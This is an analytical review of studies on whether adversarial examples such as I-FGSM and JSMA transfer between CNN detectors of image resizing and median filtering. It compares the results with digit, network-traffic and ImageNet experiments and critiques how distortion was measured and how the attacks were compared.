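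The first transfer results in this field came from camera identification, where a network identifies the model of camera that took a photograph. Güera, Bestagini and colleagues (2018), in *A Counter-Forensic Method for CNN-Based Camera Model Identification*, used both FGSM and JSMA to change the network's answer, and claimed that their method did not need direct access to the network. Marra, Gragnaniello and Verdoliva (2018), in *On the vulnerability of deep learning to adversarial attacks*, tested several networks on photographs from 29 camera models, including the case of an attacker who has only the training set. According to Barni and colleagues, the transferred attacks in that study succeeded in at most 40% of cases and often in far fewer. That figure describes cross-model transfer, because the attacker had the target's own training data, and it does not show how well an attacker with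 different photographs would do.

Barni and colleagues ran both I-FGSM and JSMA under all three kinds of mismatch. They released the results as a preprint in November 2018 and presented them in 2019 at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference.

### The detectors and the photographs

In each of the two tasks, a detector only has to decide whether an image patch is original or manipulated. In the resizing task, the manipulated patches come from photographs shrunk to 0.8 of their original size. In the median-filtering task, they come from photographs in which software has replaced each pixel with the median of the 5 by 5 square around it, which smooths away fine noise.

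The photographs came from two public collections, RAISE and VISION. The researchers took about 2,000 uncompressed photographs of 4,288 by 2,848 pixels from RAISE, shot with three cameras. They took the same number from VISION, shot with smartphones and tablets of several brands that had a similar resolution. VISION photographs are JPEG files, so the researchers used only devices with a JPEG quality setting above 97 to limit the traces of compression. They converted all the photographs to grey-scale and cut them into patches of 128 by 128 pixels.

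The two collections therefore differ in cameras and file format, but the task and image preparation are the same. A real attacker might face a larger mismatch in data. Because the cameras and the compression both differ, the results can't show which mattered more.

The researchers used two architectures. BSnet, designed by Bayar and Stamm, has three convolutional layers. Its first-layer filters must estimate each pixel from its neighbours and output the error, so the later layers receive fine texture instead of image content. GCnet has nine convolutional layers and was originally designed to detect contrast adjustments. They trained a BSnet for each task on each collection and a GCnet for each task on RAISE only, giving six networks. Accuracy on unattacked test patches ranged from 96.6% to 99.5%.

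BSnet trained on 200,000 patches per class, with at most 100 from any photograph, and made 30 passes through the data. GCnet trained on a million patches and made three passes. The networks in each cross-model pair therefore shared a collection of photographs but not exactly the same training patches.

### The attacked patches

The researchers attacked only manipulated patches, because a forger wants a manipulated image to pass as an original, not the reverse. They counted an attack as successful when the network's score for "original" rose above 0.5. Each test started with 500 patches, from which they dropped any that were already misclassified.

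The researchers seem to have attacked only the patches that both networks labelled correctly, so the number attacked probably varies from test to test. In the first resizing test, the source labelled 97.6% of the 500 patches correctly and the target 96.0%, so they made 12 and 20 errors. If they never mislabelled the same patch, both labelled the other 468 correctly. The preprint's success rate of 0.6923 equals 324 out of 468 to four decimal places, and its other rates for this pairing also fit a total of 468. The rates for the other pairings fit totals between about 487 and 500.

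### Results

The table gives the percentage success rate on the source network, then on the target network. The weaker version of I-FGSM uses step sizes in multiples of 0.001 of the pixel range, and the stronger version uses multiples of 0.01.

| Task | Source → target | I-FGSM, weaker | I-FGSM, stronger | JSMA, θ = 0.01 | JSMA, θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | BSnet on RAISE → BSnet on VISION | 100 / 4.9 | 100 / 69.2 | 99.1 / 11.5 | 100 / 78.2 |
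| Resizing | BSnet on VISION → BSnet on RAISE | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.2 | 97.9 / 0.0 | 98.9 / 0.0 |
| Median filter | BSnet on RAISE → BSnet on VISION | 100 / 4.5 | 100 / 84.5 | 98.4 / 0.2 | 100 / 1.2 |
| Median filter | BSnet on VISION → BSnet on RAISE | 100 / 7.7 | 100 / 94.1 | 98.8 / 0.8 | 100 / 1.0 |
| Resizing | BSnet on RAISE → GCnet on RAISE | 100 / 0.2 | 100 / 0.2 | 99.2 / 0.6 | 100 / 1.6 |
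| Median filter | BSnet on RAISE → GCnet on RAISE | 100 / 18.1 | 100 / 82.5 | 98.4 / 1.6 | 100 / 1.0 |
| Resizing | BSnet on VISION → GCnet on RAISE | 100 / 0.2 | 100 / 0.4 | 99.2 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.0 |
| Median filter | BSnet on VISION → GCnet on RAISE | 100 / 0.8 | 100 / 79.6 | 99.0 / 1.2 | 100 / 0.8 |

The first four rows are cross-training transfer, the next two are cross-model transfer, and the last two are cross-model-and-training transfer.

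The stronger version of I-FGSM fooled the target on more than half the patches in five of the eight pairings, and the stronger version of JSMA did so in one. With the weaker versions, the highest success rates in any pairing were 18.1% for I-FGSM and 11.5% for JSMA.

Barni and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples in image forensics are generally non-transferable. The count of tests supports this, since only six of the 32 passed 50%. But the count depends on how many weak attacks the experiment included, and the stronger I-FGSM attack transferred more often than not. *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* (2020) summarises the study as proof that adversarial examples do not transfer between forensic detectors, a much stronger claim than the table supports.

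Transfer depended more on the task than on the kind of mismatch. Stronger I-FGSM images transferred in all four median-filter pairings, at rates from 79.6% to 94.1%, but in only one of the four resizing pairings. Changing both the architecture and the data gave only slightly lower transfer rates than changing the architecture alone. For median filtering, the rates were 79.6% and 82.5% respectively, each with a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

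### A related experiment with the opposite result

The researchers suggest that median filtering is easier to detect than resizing, partly because they used a large window, and that a shallow network and a deep one therefore learn similar features. *Analysis of adversarial attacks against CNN-based image forgery detectors* (Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues, 2018), published a few months earlier, reports an experiment that makes this explanation doubtful. In that experiment, attacks on resizing detectors transferred well, but attacks on median-filter detectors often did not.

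They used FGSM to move every pixel by one grey level, the smallest change that survives rounding. The resulting PSNR of 48.1 dB lies between those of the two I-FGSM settings in the later study. They generated the attacked images using Bayar and Stamm's network, among others, and tested them on three further detectors: a conventional classifier with hand-designed features, a small convolutional network by Cozzolino and colleagues, and the 42-layer Xception network. All the detectors were trained on photographs from the same six devices, so this was cross-model transfer. The table shows the percentage of manipulated patches that each detector still caught. Before the attack, every figure was above 98%.

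| Manipulation | Hand-designed features | Cozzolino's network | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging by 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 3.28 |
| Enlarging by 1.01 | 0.95 | 5.92 | 10.18 |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 | 86.65 | 45.43 | 10.49 |
| Median filter, 7 by 7 | 99.16 | 99.96 | 26.56 |

The 7 by 7 median filter was the hardest to hide, though it should have been the easiest if a large window made attacks on median-filter detectors transfer well. Gragnaniello and colleagues infer that, at least for median filtering, the attack exploited weaknesses of one detector rather than restoring the features of an unfiltered image.

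The experiments differ in too many ways to show what caused the reversal. One enlarged photographs and the other shrank them, the windows differed in size, and Barni and colleagues' stronger attack changed each pixel two and a half times as much. The results do show that neither task's attacks always transfer better. They also weaken the claim that forensic networks resist transfer, since a change of one grey level hid nearly all the enlarged patches from detectors that the attacker had not used.

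### Resizing attacks transferred in one direction only

When built on the resizing detector trained on RAISE, the stronger I-FGSM attack fooled the detector trained on VISION on 69.2% of patches. When built on the VISION detector, it fooled the RAISE detector on 0.2%, or one patch out of nearly 490. The two detectors had the same architecture, and the attack changed pixels by an average of 2.53 grey levels in both directions, so neither the architecture nor the size of the changes can explain the difference.

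In both versions of the study, the text gives 94.1% as the success rate for the VISION resizing detector, but the table lists that figure under median filtering. This error hides part of the asymmetry, because a reader relying on the text alone would think that attacks on resizing detectors transferred well in both directions.

Barni and colleagues suggest that the training photographs affect which features a network learns, but they leave the question for later work. For median filtering, the source network trained on VISION did better than the one trained on RAISE, at 94.1% against 84.5%, so RAISE is not always the better collection for an attacker.

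The explanation may lie in the target instead. Three of the four resizing pairings had a target trained on RAISE, and every attack on those targets succeeded less than 2% of the time. The only resizing target trained on VISION misclassified most of the patches from both stronger attacks, and the weaker JSMA attack fooled it 11.5% of the time, the highest rate for that setting. That detector may have been easy to fool with any change to the patches. Random noise of the same size would have tested this, but the study reports no such control.

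Reversing the direction also changed the test patches. The RAISE resizing detector correctly labelled 97.6% of the unattacked patches in one direction and 99.6% in the other, whereas identical patches would have given identical accuracy. Each test probably used patches from the collection the source network was trained on. If so, the RAISE detector did very well on unattacked VISION patches, and difficulty with the other collection does not explain the failure to transfer.

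*Perception Matters* (2020) reports a similar asymmetry between different models that detect computer-generated faces. Images built on one detector fooled another with all three attacks tested, but images built on the second hardly ever fooled the first.

### How much of the failure comes from the data?

None of the eight pairs of networks had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. Without such a pair, the experiment can't show how much of the failure to transfer comes from training on different photographs.

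Images from the weaker I-FGSM attack on the median-filter detector trained on RAISE fooled the VISION detector on 4.5% of patches. This figure alone doesn't show how much the change of collection contributed to the failure. If the images had fooled a second RAISE detector on only 5% of patches, the change of collection would have made almost no difference, and training a separate detector on the same collection would have been enough to stop the attack. If they had fooled the second RAISE detector on 60%, the data would account for most of the failure. Barni and colleagues ask whether a mismatch in the training procedure would be enough to prevent transfer.

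Each combination of architecture, collection and task also had only one trained network, so a single unusual network could affect several rows of the table. A later experiment gives some idea of how much the results vary. Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, used the same two collections and both of the earlier architectures. Their basic I-FGSM attack stopped as soon as it fooled the source, with distortion close to that of the earlier weaker attack:

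| Task | Source → target | Barni and colleagues | Li, Tondi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median filter | BSnet on RAISE → BSnet on VISION | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| Resizing | BSnet on RAISE → BSnet on VISION | 4.9% | 12.8% |
| Median filter | BSnet on RAISE → GCnet on RAISE | 18.1% | 23.2% |
| Resizing | BSnet on RAISE → GCnet on RAISE | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Median filter | BSnet on VISION → GCnet on RAISE | 0.8% | 2.6% |
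| Resizing | BSnet on VISION → GCnet on RAISE | 0.2% | 2.0% |

The rates stayed low, although three of the six more than doubled. Li, Tondi and colleagues also used VGG-16, a larger network designed for everyday photographs, as both source and target. The same kind of attack transferred from the network trained on RAISE to the one trained on VISION for 7.8% of median-filtered patches and 7.6% of resized ones. Low transfer between networks trained on different data is therefore not unique to BSnet at this attack strength.

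### One step was usually enough

The distortion figures explain why the stronger I-FGSM attack did so much better than the weaker one. The stronger attack's largest change to any pixel averaged 2.55 grey levels, or one step, in all eight pairings. The weaker attack's smallest step is 0.255 grey levels (0.001 × 255), and its largest change averaged 0.25 to 0.27 in seven pairings and 0.33 in the eighth. In most cases, then, the source network misclassified the patch after one of these smaller steps.

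The resizing detector trained on RAISE was slightly harder to fool. One step of 0.255 levels gives a PSNR of 60.0 dB, and doubling the change lowers the PSNR by 6 dB. This detector's average was 58.5 dB, so about a quarter of its patches probably needed two steps, assuming none needed more. When Li, Tondi and colleagues counted the steps directly for a VGG-16 median-filter detector, they also found one or two were enough.

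Both versions of the attack start with the sign of the gradient at the original patch. When one step is enough, they add the same pattern of lighter and darker pixels, and the only difference is that the stronger version makes each change ten times as large. For median filtering between the two BSnets, the tenfold increase raised the success rate on the target network from 4.5% to 84.5% in one direction and from 7.7% to 94.1% in the other.

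Only a tenth of the stronger change was needed to fool the source network. The rest moved the patch further past the source's boundary between the two classes, so it more often crossed the target's boundary too. But in the three resizing pairings with a target trained on RAISE, the success rate was still below 0.5% after the tenfold increase.

Barni and colleagues ran both attacks with Foolbox, a software library for measuring a network's robustness. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) define robustness in *Foolbox* as the average size of the smallest change that fools the network, and their I-FGSM code searches for the step size that minimizes this change. That is a sensible way to test one network, but an attacker who cares about transfer would choose a larger change, as later attacks do by design. The weaker results therefore measure how well a minimal-distortion attack transfers.

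Barni and colleagues report that the larger change made by the stronger I-FGSM attack left visible artefacts, especially in smooth areas, even though a PSNR of 40 dB is not very low. A forger who needs to deceive a person as well as a detector might not accept these artefacts.

The step sizes also help explain why rounding mainly weakened the attack on the source. Rounding undoes a single step of 0.255 levels, but it slightly enlarges the stronger attack by turning a step of 2.55 levels into 3. The researchers give no figures for the rounded images.

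### How few pixels JSMA changed

The study does not report how many pixels JSMA altered, but the mean change and the PSNR allow an estimate. Suppose that the attack changes *k* of the patch's 16,384 pixels by an equal amount *d* and leaves the others alone. Then

mean change = *k* × *d* / 16,384

RMSD² = *k* × *d*² / 16,384

Dividing the square of the first equation by the second removes *d*:

*k* = 16,384 × (mean change)² / RMSD²

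For the median-filter detector trained on RAISE, with θ = 0.1, the mean change was 0.03 grey levels and the PSNR was 49.6 dB (an RMSD of 0.84). The formula gives *k* ≈ 21 pixels, or about 0.13% of the patch. Because the mean change is reported to only two decimals, *k* could be anywhere from 15 to 28.

A second calculation gives a similar answer. A mean change of 0.03 over 16,384 pixels adds up to about 490 grey levels. Each change at θ = 0.1 moves a pixel by up to 25.5 levels, so the attack made about 19 changes. The estimate is also about 20 pixels for the VISION median-filter detector, and about 50 for the RAISE resizing detector. For the VISION resizing detector, it is probably fewer than 13.

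The study's preprint gives JSMA a limit of 2,000 iterations, while the conference version says there was no limit. A limit of 2,000 could have affected only the most difficult patches. Foolbox's JSMA changes one pixel per iteration, and by these estimates the average attack on the RAISE resizing detector needed only about 260 changes, even with the smaller θ of 0.01. The success rates in the two versions are identical apart from rounding.

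JSMA transferred successfully only once, from the RAISE resizing detector, the source on which it changed the most pixels. The number of changed pixels doesn't explain the success, because attacks on the same detector with almost the same distortion fooled GCnet on only 1.6% of patches.

### Were the two attacks compared fairly?

Barni and colleagues state that JSMA images were generally less transferable, and suggest that an attack on so few pixels overfits the source network. I-FGSM may also have transferred better because it pushed images further past the source's decision border. They report that after a successful JSMA attack, the source's average score for "original" was between 0.5 and 0.6, barely past the border. After I-FGSM, it was always much higher, and often above 0.9. JSMA might have transferred better if it had continued changing pixels until the source's score was as high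 as it was after I-FGSM.

The researchers did not match the attacks for distortion. The stronger I-FGSM attack had a PSNR of 40.0 dB, against 46.0 to 50.6 dB for JSMA with θ = 0.1, so its RMSD was two to three times as large. Its mean change was at least 36 times as large. But JSMA's largest change to a single pixel was 32 to 71 grey levels, against 2.55 for I-FGSM. No choice of θ could have matched the attacks on all three measures, but the researchers could have matched them on one.

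The weaker versions allow a fairer comparison by PSNR, at 55.0 to 58.5 dB for JSMA and 58.5 to 59.9 dB for I-FGSM. JSMA made larger changes by this measure, yet it did worse in three of the four median-filter pairings: 0.2% against 4.5%, 0.8% against 7.7%, and 1.6% against 18.1%. These results are better evidence of a real disadvantage for JSMA than those from the stronger versions, because here I-FGSM did not benefit from a larger RMSD.

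For resizing, however, JSMA transferred from RAISE to VISION more often than the gradient attack at both strengths, with success rates of 11.5% against 4.9% for the weaker versions and 78.2% against 69.2% for the stronger ones. The stronger JSMA attack did so even though its PSNR was 6 dB higher, so changing few pixels did not prevent the attack from transferring to a network trained on different photographs.

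## Do saliency-map attacks transfer less in general?

Barni and colleagues suggested that JSMA transferred poorly between forensic detectors because an attack on so few pixels overfits the source network, changing pixels that matter to that network but not to others. If so, JSMA should also transfer less than gradient attacks do on other kinds of data, at least when the changes are of similar size. Experiments on handwritten digits and network traffic do not show this consistently, and few of them compared attacks that made changes of similar size.

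### Handwritten digits

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016), by largely the same team that introduced JSMA, made an early direct comparison. Its attacker can send images to the target network and read the labels it returns, but does not know the network's architecture or training data. The attacker collects a few images, gets their labels from the target and trains a source network on them. The attacker then shifts each image slightly in a direction that changes the source's output, gets labels for the new images from the target, and retrains the source on the enlarged collection. Each round doubles the collection, so six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400.

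This differs from cross-training transfer because the source learns from the target's outputs, which seem to make up for a lot of missing data. In one test, the target was a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. The researchers started one source from 150 MNIST images and another from 100 digits they had drawn with a laptop trackpad. With ε = 0.3, FGSM images built on the first source fooled the target 84.24% of the time, and those built on the second fooled it 78.72% of the time.

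To compare the two attacks, Papernot and colleagues trained their own MNIST target and nine source networks with different architectures. FGSM with ε = 0.4 fooled the target on 43.48% to 75.74% of images, depending on the source, with an average of 59.7%. They modified JSMA to continue until it had altered a fixed number of pixels, rather than stopping when the source gave the wrong label. Its average transfer rate was 14.70% when it altered 56 of the 784 pixels and 55.53% when it altered 224.

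The original JSMA altered only about 32 pixels on average before it stopped, so early stopping probably explains much of its low transfer on digits. But altering 224 pixels changes more than a quarter of the image, which might make a network misclassify it even if the attacker chose the pixels at random.

The researchers then compared the attacks at equal mean change and found similar transfer rates, with FGSM ahead on some source networks and JSMA on others. The result depends on the measure they chose. Suppose that the gradient attack moves every pixel by ε, and the sparse attack moves a fraction *p* of the pixels by *d*. Ignoring pixels that reach black or white, the two attacks match when

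*p* = ε / *d*, for equal mean change

*p* = (ε / *d*)², for equal RMSD and therefore equal PSNR

With ε = 0.4 and *d* = 1, JSMA may alter 40% of the pixels under the first rule but only 16%, or about 125 pixels, under the second. JSMA's transfer rate was 14.70% with 56 pixels altered and 55.53% with 224, so at equal PSNR it would probably have transferred less often than FGSM, which averaged 59.7%. The experiment can therefore support either a tie or a win for FGSM, depending on how one measures distortion.

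The changes were also much larger than in the forensic tests. An ε of 0.4 is 102 grey levels, compared with 2.55 in the stronger forensic attack, and the gradient attack took only one step. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about small changes made by I-FGSM.

### Network traffic in 2021

In *Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks*, Nowroozi, Mekdad and colleagues (2021) ran I-FGSM, JSMA and three other attacks on three datasets. N-BaIoT contains traffic from nine internet-connected devices in normal use and after infection by botnets (networks of hijacked machines). DGA contains legitimate domain names and names that malware generated. RIPE Atlas contains measurements from sensors that monitor the internet.

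The researchers arranged the data in patches of 64 by 64 values, as if they were images. They used two architectures, SPRITZ1 with nine convolutional layers and SPRITZ2 with fifteen. They tested each attack on 250 inputs and counted transfer as successful if more than half fooled the target.

The table shows the percentage of attacked inputs that fooled the target. "Failed" means the attack did not work on the source, and a dash means the researchers reported no test.

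| Source → target | I-FGSM, ε = 0.1 | I-FGSM, ε = 0.01 | I-FGSM, ε = 0.001 | JSMA, θ = 0.1 | JSMA, θ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cross-training** | | | | | |
| SPRITZ1: N-BaIoT → DGA | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | failed |
| SPRITZ1: DGA → N-BaIoT | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 0.1 |
| SPRITZ2: N-BaIoT → DGA | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | failed |
| SPRITZ2: DGA → N-BaIoT | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | failed |
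| SPRITZ1: N-BaIoT → RIPE | 2.0 | – | – | 0.0 | – |
| **Cross-model** | | | | | |
| N-BaIoT: SPRITZ1 → SPRITZ2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 | failed |
| N-BaIoT: SPRITZ2 → SPRITZ1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.6 |
| DGA: SPRITZ1 → SPRITZ2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 9.0 |
| DGA: SPRITZ2 → SPRITZ1 | 41.0 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 | failed |
| RIPE: SPRITZ1 → SPRITZ2 | 0.0 | – | – | 1.4 | – |
| **Cross-model-and-training** | | | | | |
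| SPRITZ1 on N-BaIoT → SPRITZ2 on DGA | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | failed |
| SPRITZ2 on DGA → SPRITZ1 on N-BaIoT | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | failed |
| SPRITZ1 on N-BaIoT → SPRITZ2 on RIPE | 0.0 | – | – | 0.1 | – |

No attack had a transfer rate above 20% when the training data differed. But these datasets have much less in common than the photograph collections in the forensic tests. A change that makes infected device traffic look normal has no obvious counterpart in the domain names that another network classifies. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of how well attacks would transfer if the attacker collected similar data for the same task.

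Nowroozi and colleagues conclude that JSMA and I-FGSM transfer better than the other three attacks, especially between architectures, but this conclusion rests on very few successes. JSMA succeeded in two cross-model tests, or three if the 50.2% result counts, and I-FGSM succeeded at two settings of a single pairing. Of the other attacks, L-BFGS reached 63% once, PGD never exceeded 32%, and DeepFool never exceeded 24%.

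The comparison with PGD shows how fragile the ranking is. PGD differs from I-FGSM mainly in its random start, yet on the one pairing where I-FGSM with ε = 0.01 reached 100%, PGD reached only 32% at almost the same PSNR (28.6 and 29.2 dB). This gap suggests that something other than the type of attack decided the outcome.

JSMA's best results are just as puzzling. When the attack was transferred between the two N-BaIoT networks, from SPRITZ2 to SPRITZ1, JSMA with θ = 0.01 fooled the target on 99.6% of inputs. With θ = 0.1 it fooled the target on none, even though it changed the inputs far more (a PSNR of 22 dB instead of 41). The researchers also report that JSMA with θ = 0.01 failed on SPRITZ2 itself when the target was a DGA network, but the choice of target should not affect whether an attack succeeds on its source.

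Rates that jump between 0% and 100% could arise if a target network assigns nearly every perturbed input to one class. The study did not include a control with random noise of equal size, which would have tested this.

Its distortion figures also look unreliable. The text gives an average PSNR above 40 dB for I-FGSM, but the tables list values between 18 and 33 dB. The tables' figures for the RIPE source network are probably copying errors, because they match those for the N-BaIoT source on three attacks and those for the DGA source on the other two.

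Even so, the PSNRs of I-FGSM and JSMA happen to differ by less than 0.3 dB on N-BaIoT and DGA when SPRITZ1 is the source and ε and θ are both 0.1. In four of the seven pairings of these sources with a target, JSMA's transfer rate was higher by 6 to almost 100 percentage points. In the other three, neither attack fooled the target on more than 2% of inputs. If the tables' figures are right, they contradict the idea that JSMA generally transfers less at equal PSNR.

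### One explanation for opposite results

Nowroozi and colleagues suggest that JSMA and I-FGSM transfer more because they change the features to which the source network is most vulnerable, and so probably overfit it. But Barni and colleagues had used overfitting to explain why JSMA transferred less. The network-traffic study also offers overfitting as a reason for the low transfer between networks trained on different data.

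Overfitting to the source network cannot explain both high and low transfer. An attack overfits when it exploits features that other networks do not share, so it should transfer poorly. If JSMA changes features that matter to both networks, high transfer makes sense, but then the attack has not overfitted. Neither study measured overfitting separately from transfer, so both infer overfitting from the result it is meant to explain.

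### Stronger attacks on network traffic

In *Unscrambling the Rectification of Adversarial Attacks Transferability across Computer Networks*, Nowroozi, Ghelichkhani and colleagues (2023) addressed early stopping. They argued that attack libraries such as Foolbox leave adversarial examples too close to the source network's decision boundary, so they pushed each example a set distance beyond it, subject to a limit on distortion.

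The researchers trained a nine-layer network, QUB1, and a three-layer network, QUB2, on two collections of normal and malicious traffic, CIC and UNSW. Both collections are for training intrusion detectors, so they have more in common with each other than device traffic and domain names do. The researchers measured results on 500 inputs and lowered the threshold for successful transfer from 50% to 40%.

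On UNSW data, attacks transferred between the architectures in both directions. From QUB1 to QUB2, FGSM fooled the target on 63% to 77% of inputs and JSMA on 59% to 61%, a small to moderate lead for FGSM. The comparison is roughly fair by PSNR, which was about 41 dB for both attacks.

From QUB2 to QUB1, FGSM reached 100% and JSMA 85% to 87%, but the distortion was much larger, with PSNR falling to about 26 dB for FGSM and 32 dB for JSMA. FGSM's RMSD was therefore about twice JSMA's, so its higher rate in this direction does not show that it would transfer better at equal distortion.

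JSMA does better than I-FGSM over the full set of pairings. The table gives the success rate on the target network and, in brackets, the PSNR in decibels, with ε and θ both set to 0.1. Every attack in the table fooled the source network on 100% of inputs.

| Source → target | I-FGSM | JSMA |
|---|---|---|
| **Cross-training** | | |
| QUB1: UNSW → CIC | 90% (41.1) | 83% (41.1) |
| QUB1: CIC → UNSW | 97% (41.9) | 98% (50.9) |
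| QUB2: UNSW → CIC | 98% (35.6) | 67% (32.4) |
| QUB2: CIC → UNSW | 54% (40.4) | 99% (42.9) |
| **Cross-model** | | |
| UNSW: QUB1 → QUB2 | 80% (40.4) | 61% (41.4) |
| UNSW: QUB2 → QUB1 | 88% (36.0) | 87% (32.2) |
| CIC: QUB1 → QUB2 | 83% (42.0) | 92% (44.7) |
| CIC: QUB2 → QUB1 | 63% (40.6) | 98% (42.3) |
| **Cross-model-and-training** | | |
| QUB1 on UNSW → QUB2 on CIC | 73% (39.3) | 91% (41.3) |
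| QUB1 on CIC → QUB2 on UNSW | 79% (42.1) | 97% (46.6) |
| QUB2 on UNSW → QUB1 on CIC | 73% (35.7) | 87% (32.2) |
| QUB2 on CIC → QUB1 on UNSW | 94% (41.1) | 98% (40.6) |

JSMA transferred more often than I-FGSM in eight of the twelve pairings, and in six of those eight it also had the higher PSNR. It led in all six pairings with a source trained on CIC, but in only two of the six with a source trained on UNSW. The source's training data seem to affect which attack transfers better. In the three pairings where the PSNRs agree within 1 dB, I-FGSM led twice, by 7 and 19 points, and JSMA led once, by 4 points.

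These results are much less reliable than their size suggests. In the published description of the method, the first loop checks whether the example fools both the source and the target. If the experiments followed this description, they did not measure pure transfer, because an attacker who cannot query the target could not run that loop.

The tables also contain apparent copying errors. For QUB1, the FGSM results from UNSW to CIC are identical to those from CIC to UNSW, including the distortion. In the pairing from QUB2 on UNSW to QUB1 on CIC, the L-BFGS row exactly repeats a JSMA row. I-FGSM in that pairing also falls from 82% to 2% when ε changes from 0.01 to 0.001, although the PSNR hardly changes.

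Nowroozi and colleagues credit their method for the rise in transfer since the 2021 study. But they also changed the datasets and one of the architectures, and they do not report results for the unmodified attacks on CIC and UNSW. They also did not test random noise of the same size as a control, so some of the high transfer rates may come from target networks that any disturbance of that size would fool.

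### Everyday photographs

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested transfer among 18 ImageNet networks, giving 306 source-target pairs. They included EAD-L1 rather than JSMA. EAD-L1 limits a combination of the L1 and L2 norms of the change to the image. Limiting the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels, tends to leave many pixels unchanged. They also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which limits only the L2 norm.

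For untargeted attacks, FGSM transferred best, followed by I-FGSM, EAD-L1 and the Carlini-Wagner attack. This ranking is consistent with the view that attacks that concentrate their changes transfer less, but the gradient attacks may have led simply because they were allowed larger changes. The researchers ran I-FGSM with limits of 0.1 to 0.3 of the pixel range, or about 26 to 77 grey levels, while EAD-L1 and the Carlini-Wagner attack searched for small changes.

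EAD-L1 and the Carlini-Wagner attack are easier to compare, because both minimise distortion and have a setting that pushes the image further past the source model's decision boundary. EAD-L1 transferred better, even though its L1 term favours sparser changes. Su and colleagues did not match these two attacks for distortion either, but the result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that sparser changes transfer less.

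Each attack transferred better with a larger budget. I-FGSM transferred more often with a higher ε but less often with more iterations, and EAD-L1 transferred more often when it pushed images further past the decision boundary. Images built on the two VGG networks transferred well with every attack, whereas most images built on other networks transferred only within the same family of architectures. All 18 networks classify ImageNet photographs, so these results show transfer between models but not the effect of different training data.

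### Newer sparse attacks

Researchers have since developed other sparse attacks, which, like JSMA, limit the number of pixels they change. *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes the existing sparse methods as poorly transferable. It proposes training a second network, called a generator, to produce the changes, instead of searching for pixels separately on each image. The generator learns from many images, which is meant to keep it from fitting the peculiarities of the source network.

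*Sparse-PGD* (2024) adapts projected gradient descent to a limit on the number of changed pixels and claims a high transfer success rate. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested Sparse-PGD and three other conventional sparse attacks by creating images on ResNet-50 and trying them on five other convolutional networks. All four attacks fooled ResNet-50 almost every time, but none had an average success rate above 20.27% on the other networks. The two papers may have used different networks and pixel limits, so their claims do not necessarily conflict.

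The 2026 paper attributes the low rates to overfitting, with better evidence than the forensic study had. Three attacks designed for transfer, including the 2021 generator, averaged between 25.23% and 32.99% while changing a similar share of pixels. A new method that adjusts the share of changed pixels during the generator's training raised one of them from 32.99% to 42.09% and the 2021 generator from 25.23% to 40.83%, while slightly reducing the number of changed pixels.

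Transfer can therefore rise by more than half even when an attack changes no more pixels. If a sparse attack fits its source too closely, the cause is at least partly how it chooses pixels and how strongly it changes them, not just how few it changes. However, the new method raised a third attack's success by only 0.3 points, and it lowered success on two of the five targets by up to 4.92 points.

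Sparse attacks can also work without gradients. *STROKE* (2026) covers about 2% of an image with simple shapes and sends up to 10,000 trial images to the source network to find an effective arrangement. These images transferred moderately well between related convolutional networks, but less well between convolutional networks and transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The paper's success rate counts any change in the target's label, so it may include images the target had already mislabelled.

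### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test of JSMA against I-FGSM would measure transfer over a range of distortions and report the results separately for equal mean change and equal PSNR. If I-FGSM moves every pixel in a forensic patch by 2.55 grey levels and JSMA moves its chosen pixels by 25.5, JSMA can change 1,638 pixels at equal mean change but only 164 at equal PSNR. In the forensic experiment, JSMA probably changed about 50 pixels or fewer, so it distorted the patch much less than I-FGSM did by either measure.

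Even at equal distortion, one attack may push its images further past the source network's decision boundary than the other. The experiment should therefore also compare transfer at equal source scores, for example when the source network gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9 under both attacks. If JSMA still transferred less at equal distortion and equal scores, its choice of pixels would be a plausible cause.

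The experiment would also need noise controls matched to each attack and several networks trained on each dataset, including pairs that differ only in their random starting weights.

None of the comparisons described here meets these conditions. The 2016 test on digits comes closest, since it matched the mean change and made JSMA continue past the boundary, but it used one-step FGSM and a source network trained on the target's labels. The network-traffic studies used different training data but did not deliberately match PSNR. Whether JSMA transfers less than I-FGSM between networks trained on different data therefore remains open, and the forensic results alone are not enough to show that it does in general.

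## How much does transfer fall as the training data grow further apart?

Two training sets can be separate samples from one collection, photographs of the same things from different websites, or, furthest apart, data for different tasks with different labels. If this distance determined whether adversarial examples transfer, success rates should fall steadily from the first case to the last. Measuring that fall requires knowing how often an attack transfers when the training data are identical, a baseline the forensic experiments lacked.

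### Same data, different starting weights

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) measured transfer from one convolutional network to 100 others trained on MNIST digits. All the networks had the same architecture, training procedure and training images. Only their random starting weights differed.

The study took 1,000 test images and built 100 adversarial versions of each with a variant of HopSkipJump, an attack that follows the source network's decision boundary towards the original image. Every adversarial image fooled the source network by construction, but only barely, because the attack stops very close to the boundary. The study does not report how much the images were distorted.

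On average, an adversarial image fooled 8% of the targets, and only 2% of the targets gave it the same wrong label as the source. In a second test, which used 101 copies of the larger VGG-19 network trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, these averages were 36% and 23%.

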